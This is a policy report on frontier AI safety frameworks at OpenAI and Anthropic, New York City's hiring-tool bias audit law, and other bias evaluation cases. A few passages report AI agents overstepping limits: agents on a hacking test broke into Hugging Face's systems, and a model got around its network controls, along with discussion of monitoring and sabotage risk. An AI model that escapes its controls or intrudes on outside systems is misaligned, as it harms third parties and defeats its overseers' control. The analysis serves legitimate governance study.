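OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It was still rewriting the framework eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and does not appear to have published the new version before Astra's release. *Path to Astra* uses the old thresholds, and OpenAI described its safeguards for Critical models there and in the system card rather than in a revised framework.

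OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued with smaller ones. It could argue that Astra only became Critical on 1 September, after it had specified the safeguards. A critic could reply that the framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, and that a standard published two days before a product's launch is likely to fit that product. OpenAI probably complied with the wording of the halt clause, but it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it.

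The framework also accounts for only part of the delay. The two-week pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the prospect of a Critical rating did lead to substantial new precautions. After 7 August, OpenAI extended required monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools. It also imposed its strictest security rules on all Astra work and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they complied. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

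OpenAI has since stopped work for safety reasons. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got around its network controls on 20 September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

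A Critical rating doesn't stop a release, though. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a second Critical model, built specifically to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month. In practice, the rating has led to stronger safeguards and restricted access rather than the halt that someone reading the framework in 2025 might well have expected.

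### How the pledge to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally defined capability levels and the protections each level required, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

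At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments were voluntary, and the companies could choose their own thresholds.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in several ways, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one domain to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and made the policy more flexible, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing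 margin is more worrying because it was meant to give warning before a model became dangerous.

The bigger change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic only to the first. The stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

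Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must at least match them. If three companies were within months of each other and one had weak safeguards, neither promise would require a delay. Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

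The collective action argument seems stronger for some risks than for others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest protections, so one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival's model is just as capable and easier to misuse. But if a model might sabotage the company that built it, each developer that runs such a model adds a separate danger, and a developer that pauses removes that danger. Anthropic doesn't make this distinction in its policy when it explains why it dropped the pledge.

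The timing also suggests that Anthropic loosened its rules as they began to constrain it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. But it also responded to that problem by publishing a report, not yet required by the policy, on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

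Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an external review of these reports. Anthropic also promises that its safeguards to stop models from helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons will stay at least as strong as they are now.

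Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the same revision removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies and other measures.

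### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed recent grading of these frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, a supporting quotation and the reasoning.

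Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores are not due only to immature science. The gap between the median and best existing practice was widest on governance, including who takes decisions and who checks them, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

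There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact scores. One of the graders also helped write the benchmark that the criteria follow, and the scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its 34% applies to a version that has since been replaced. The finding about vague language is more robust because the Astra case also shows the problem. OpenAI disclosed a lot about what it did, but it is still hard to say what its framework would have forbidden.

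Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is thinner. Anthropic's list of its shortfalls is useful but self-reported. The company has now promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review will cover only whether it followed its procedures.

### Should companies write the thresholds?

The best argument for leaving this to the companies is that they know their models and can change a test when it stops working. When OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included the contents of ExploitBench, it could build a replacement without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic similarly said in 2024 that it no longer specified its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them each time.

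But this is an argument for flexible tests, and the companies have also made their obligations flexible. OpenAI cannot work out how much risk the public should bear by finding a better way to measure hacking skill. Anthropic made its pledge conditional on competitors because of a view about competition, not a discovery about AI models. That view may be right, but the company has no special authority on the question and has an obvious interest in it. Anthropic seems to agree up to a point, since it says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

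Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such logs, which let outsiders see a retreat but don't prevent the companies from making one.

### What the law adds to a promise

Laws like SB 53 require companies to publish a risk framework and follow it, which supporters argue turns the companies' promises into duties. California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, whereas before 2026 the main consequence was public embarrassment. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a court would struggle to enforce a promise to "strongly consider" something.

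The companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework there as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The separation has innocent reasons, such as the laws' differing definitions of catastrophic risk, but it may put the promises a state can most easily enforce in the compliance document and leave the more ambitious ones voluntary. The attorney general could perhaps still enforce the voluntary promises through the ban on misleading statements about risk.

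A framework may comply with the rules and still be weak. The research organisation METR (2025) published a template for developers, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The EU requires more than the American states do, because developers who rely on the Code must supply a framework that meets specified criteria.

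Unlike companies' own frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2023, gives general advice to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. It has no capability thresholds, so no test result would trigger a particular safeguard. The framework is voluntary, though laws can give it some weight. Texas, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation of its AI law through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's companion guide on generative AI.

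## Did New York City's bias audit law make hiring tools fairer?

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has measured them for bias within the past year. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, and its audit requirement is probably the most closely studied of any for AI. The city prescribes the test, whereas companies choose their own tests in their risk frameworks. The law doesn't require any particular result, and none of the three main studies of it measured whether it changed who gets hired.

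### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or people up for promotion, but only if the output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

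An employer that uses such a tool must get a new audit every year and publish a summary on its website. The summary must include the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The law doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and explain how they can request another selection process. The city's rules don't require employers to provide one, so the right to "opt out" that DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes is weak.

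The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

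A bad audit result doesn't itself violate the law. Employers don't have to take any specific action after an audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. They still have to obey the ordinary laws against discrimination, which a different city agency enforces.

### How 0.60 becomes 0.96

The audit centres on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.60. The city also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Here is what happens if this employer's data goes into a pool with data from others that treat men and women alike:

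| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

The employer can comply by publishing 0.96. The rules allow it to rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before, and they set no minimum for how much of the pooled data must be its own.

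Pooling employers' data can also produce a gap between men and women that doesn't exist at any of the employers. Suppose one company has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Together they select 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.30. Pooling different kinds of job can have the same effect, since DCWP doesn't require the pooled employers to have used the tool for similar positions.

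Missing data is a separate problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex and DCWP doesn't let auditors infer it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that 83% of published audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have. If a tool is known to have selected *s* of *n* people in a group, and all *x* applicants of unknown background also belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

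For example, a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.90. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women the tool rejected, the rate for women falls to 45/120 and the ratio to 0.75. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate these bounds could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case can't hold for every group at once, because the same unknown applicants can't belong to all of them. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

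When a group is small, one person's score can change its ratio a lot. One of the city's worked examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men, out of 168 people, are just above that limit. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios in the reports they read, mostly those for Indigenous groups, so the law provides the least information about some of the people it was meant to protect.

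Tools that score applicants are also harder to audit, because they don't select anyone until the employer chooses a cut-off. For these tools, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

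### What 0.8 means in law

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, a threshold that comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines. Under that rule, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

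A ratio of 0.7 therefore doesn't prove illegal discrimination. An employer may be able to justify the gap, for instance by showing that the tool measures something the job requires. An employer with a ratio of 0.9 can still be sued. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. A tool that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60, the same as the employer's in the table, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. If the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would very probably not be due to chance.

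Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or any other threshold. It requires employers to publish exactly the figures that someone would need to apply the rule, and leaves the rest to other laws. (Some discrimination lawsuits over hiring tools have gone ahead without any such audit.)

### Few employers publish, and silence proves little

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites, looking for audit reports and notices. After the researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers, they had 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published a report.

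Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer for which no report was found might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere obscure. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

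The city's definition of a covered tool causes much of the uncertainty. Two employers could buy the same scoring software and face different requirements. One gives the score 40% of the weight and three other criteria 20% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and three other criteria 25% each, so it doesn't need one, provided it never uses the score to overrule its other conclusions. An applicant to both can't see these weights, and may well be scored by the same software each time but protected by the law at only one employer. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

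The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email. But their difficulty finding documents still matters, because the law is supposed to help job seekers decide where to apply. Even applicants who find an audit can't compare the tool with the human reviewers who would otherwise read their applications, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for those reviewers.

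Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, searched for published audits for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports were often hard to interpret. In 86% of the audits, the team couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires. Some employers appeared to have posted the same results as others, probably because of pooling. About one report in six used invented "test data", which the rules permit when there is too little real data. DCWP has set no standards for test data, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure anything about the tool.

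The two studies give very different figures for how often audits find a gap, in large part because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (They also say 96% were above 0.8, which doesn't match their own count.) Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The city's sample audits contain 23 ratios each, with two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 2% chance of falling below 0.8, roughly 40% of audits would have at least one low ratio.

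All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Some of these gaps could reflect real discrimination and others noise from very small groups.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which employees of audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have a ratio below 0.8 for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Interviews can't show how common this is, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while withholding it risks a modest fine that the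 employer will probably never have to pay.

### The city found one problem and the state found seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the review in detail. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out the bias audits the law requires and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives similar figures.

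DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none. It does show that DCWP missed problems in documents it already had. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

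The staff also tested the complaint line by calling the city's 311 number with made-up complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few.

A better phone line would fix only part of this. DCWP asks people who complain for the tool's name and type and the suspected violation. Applicants whom an employer never notified usually won't know that a tool was used, which makes failure to notify, the most basic violation of the law, one of the hardest to report.

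DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and check whether employers renew them every year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it.

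Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers to expect more investigations and higher penalties, though it reported no new case. It is unclear whether tougher enforcement has followed.

### What would fix the law?

The test calls and the 17 missed problems make weak enforcement the easiest explanation to support. If it is the main one, many employers are breaking the rules because nobody checks, and a few well-publicised fines should produce many more audits and notices without any change to the law. The published audits should also improve.

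But if the law's narrow scope is the bigger problem, more inspections would mostly find employers with a legal reason for not publishing an audit, and others would officially give a tool's score less weight to become exempt. The 23 employers who said the law didn't apply to them fit this explanation, though only 26 replied to the survey, and employers that know they are breaking the law have little reason to answer. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it produces, such as a score or ranking of job seekers, however much weight the employer claims to give it. If they are right about scope, this change would increase the number of audits even without more city spending on enforcement.

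Others blame the metric. They argue that even a complete set of audits would reveal little about discrimination, because pooled data and the median score hide what happens at any one employer. An auditor could test this fairly easily by taking the raw data from a few willing employers, calculating the ratios for each job at the cut-off the employer really used, and comparing them with the published figures. If the figures were close, the complaint about the metric would matter less than it seems to. If they often differed as much as 0.60 and 0.96, publishing more of the same audits could do harm by reassuring people without good reason.

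A fourth explanation is that the law puts the duty on the wrong party. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and DCWP says vendors aren't responsible for the audit. The employer and its auditor often can't see how the model works or what data the vendor trained it on. If this is the main obstacle, making vendors responsible should produce better audits and leave far fewer companies to supervise. Wright and colleagues think the city targeted employers partly because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national law might be needed. But a vendor doesn't choose the cut-off or decide how much the score counts. Its audit would have to pool customers' data or guess how they use the tool, which would bring back the problems with the metric. A better law would probably make vendors test the tool and employers report what happened to their own applicants.

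All four problems are probably real. Enforcement would be the easiest to improve, but better enforcement alone would mostly produce more audits of the present kind, and employers would still have an incentive to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, and they point out that employers currently have no legal protection when they publish an unfavourable one. A strict minimum of 0.8 would fail some tools by chance when groups are small, and would encourage auditors and employers to look for the data that gives the best ratio. Legal protection would lead employers to publish more bad results, but could weaken the legal case of people those tools had rejected.

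### Has hiring changed?

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They could conclude little from comparing them, because some follow-ups used data from the same period as the earlier report and others didn't show whether the vendor had changed the tool. The Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law, not how the law affected applicants.

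There is a little evidence that the law changed what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they need a tool at all. If an employer abandons a biased tool, that tool can no longer harm its applicants, but the human reviewers who replace it may be more or less biased than the tool was.

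To find out, researchers would need to know whom employers hired as well as whom their tools selected. They could compare hiring rates by race and sex at covered employers before and after July 2023 with those at similar employers outside the city, but they would need the employers' records to learn which of them had used a tool. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a published report on the effects of automated employment tools, which may provide some evidence. But the law's title refers to effects "on employees", so the study may leave out applicants whom the tools rejected.

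## When have bias evaluations changed a product, a programme or a ruling?

Bias evaluations have had clearer effects outside New York City's audit law, mostly through tests that no law required. Academic researchers' published tests led three companies to fix their face-analysis software, Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after testing it, and US authorities forced changes on Facebook and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. A lawsuit against the software company Workday could matter more than any of these cases, but so far the court has let Workday keep its bias tests secret.

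### Face-analysis software before and after a public test

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

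Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
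| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the field has, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used and could have tuned their products to them. Still, all three had released new versions by the second test, and it's unlikely that they all fixed the same weakness at the same time by coincidence. The only pressure on them was publicity and whatever their customers said to them.

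The companies fixed a fairly narrow problem. Guessing the sex of a politician in a clear portrait is much easier than identifying a suspect in a blurry video, and a more accurate product can still be misused. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police, at least for a time. Those decisions came during the protests over George Floyd's murder, which probably mattered more than a two-year-old study, though campaigners had used the study's figures.

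### Facebook's advertisements and a court-supervised target

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's software then decides which members of it see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. To test the second step, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought advertisements for different jobs and gave them the same target audience. The advertisements for lumber jobs nevertheless reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies one that was 75% Black.

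The study gave measured evidence that delivery alone could skew an advertisement's audience, but it didn't start the case. The US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination a few days before the study appeared, and the charge already covered how Facebook delivered advertisements. In June 2022 the Justice Department settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it, and corrects delivery while the advertisement runs.

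The settlement is the only case here that turned a bias measurement into a legally binding target. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures, and a court was to supervise the arrangement until June 2026.

Even so, Meta could meet the target without showing housing advertisements to more people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. The settlement also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing an advertisement less often to the favoured group, rather than more often to the other group.

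### Amsterdam drops a model, and Rite Aid loses one

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for caseworkers to investigate. The city had good reason to be careful, since a scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare-benefit fraud had brought down the Dutch government in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that in early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap, but in a 2023 pilot on real applications the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

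Amsterdam ended the project that year, partly because of the bias and partly because the model hadn't proved better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. A welfare recipients' council had also opposed the project from early on, and the alderman in charge had to answer for it politically. The evaluation worked as its designers intended, since the city stopped before using the model at full scale. The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose mistakes may also affect some groups more than others.

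In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops without checking its accuracy beforehand or tracking its false alarms afterwards. The company used the system from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system had produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing.

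The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. The FTC claimed that the company had treated consumers unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions, so the agency did not have to prove that the company broke a discrimination law. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. It had switched the cameras off in 2020, after Reuters reporters showed it their findings, so the press had more to do with ending the practice than the settlement did. The settlement may have had more effect on other retailers, who learned that failing to test could itself be illegal.

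### Workday and the evidence a court gets to see

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him, by his account, 80 to 100 times. He mainly argues disparate impact, meaning that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The court had to decide whether a software vendor can be sued on this basis. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in 2024, and in May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed too.

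The judge has not yet decided whether the case against Workday can go forward as a class action for race, sex and disability as well as age. Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reported the applicants' request in September. On 10 November Workday opposed it and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

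The applicants' evidence is largely statistical. Duane Morris' *Job Applicants Seek Class Certification In Mobley v. Workday AI Bias Suit*, a podcast by lawyers who represent employers, reports their claim that rejections of Black applicants differ from what one would expect by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. These figures show that the gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, but not how big they are, so a judge would also want the impact ratios. If a tool selected 10% of a million men and 9.5% of a million women, the rates would be about 12 standard deviations apart, yet the impact ratio would be 0.95.

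Showing a disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The applicants must also tie it to a particular practice. The defendant can then try to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. An evaluation could help at each stage, for instance if a vendor had tested two versions of a tool and sold the more biased one.

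Workday mainly disputes the link between the disparity and its software. It argues that its customers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

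A good evaluation could do much to settle this dispute. An assessor could compare the gaps between groups at employers that do and don't use a feature, and look at what happened when an employer switched the feature on. But that requires applicants' records, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data. She found that Workday did not control the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

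The judge also ruled that Workday could withhold its own bias tests from the people suing it. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously, but the judge held that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive legal privilege.

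I would not read the ruling as a complete defeat for the applicants.

The judge ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools as its customers and the reports are relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that she said even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". But Maatman and colleagues advised employers to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. Companies that follow this advice may test more but disclose less.

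### Colorado replaces a duty to prevent bias with a duty to explain

In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to carry out impact assessments every year. The law never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both requirements, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change partly to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis.

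The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A company must tell people that it uses an automated tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. It would therefore probably cover an employer who gives a tool's score 25% of the weight in a decision, and who can fall outside New York City's law. But Colorado's law does not require anyone to measure the tool for bias.

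Developers must tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and risks. A developer that has never tested for bias may have none to report, so this duty could discourage testing. But the law also provides that both developers and their customers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and that courts must divide the fault between them. It voids contracts that shift this liability between them, so a vendor in Colorado would find it harder to argue, as Workday does, that only the employer made the decision.

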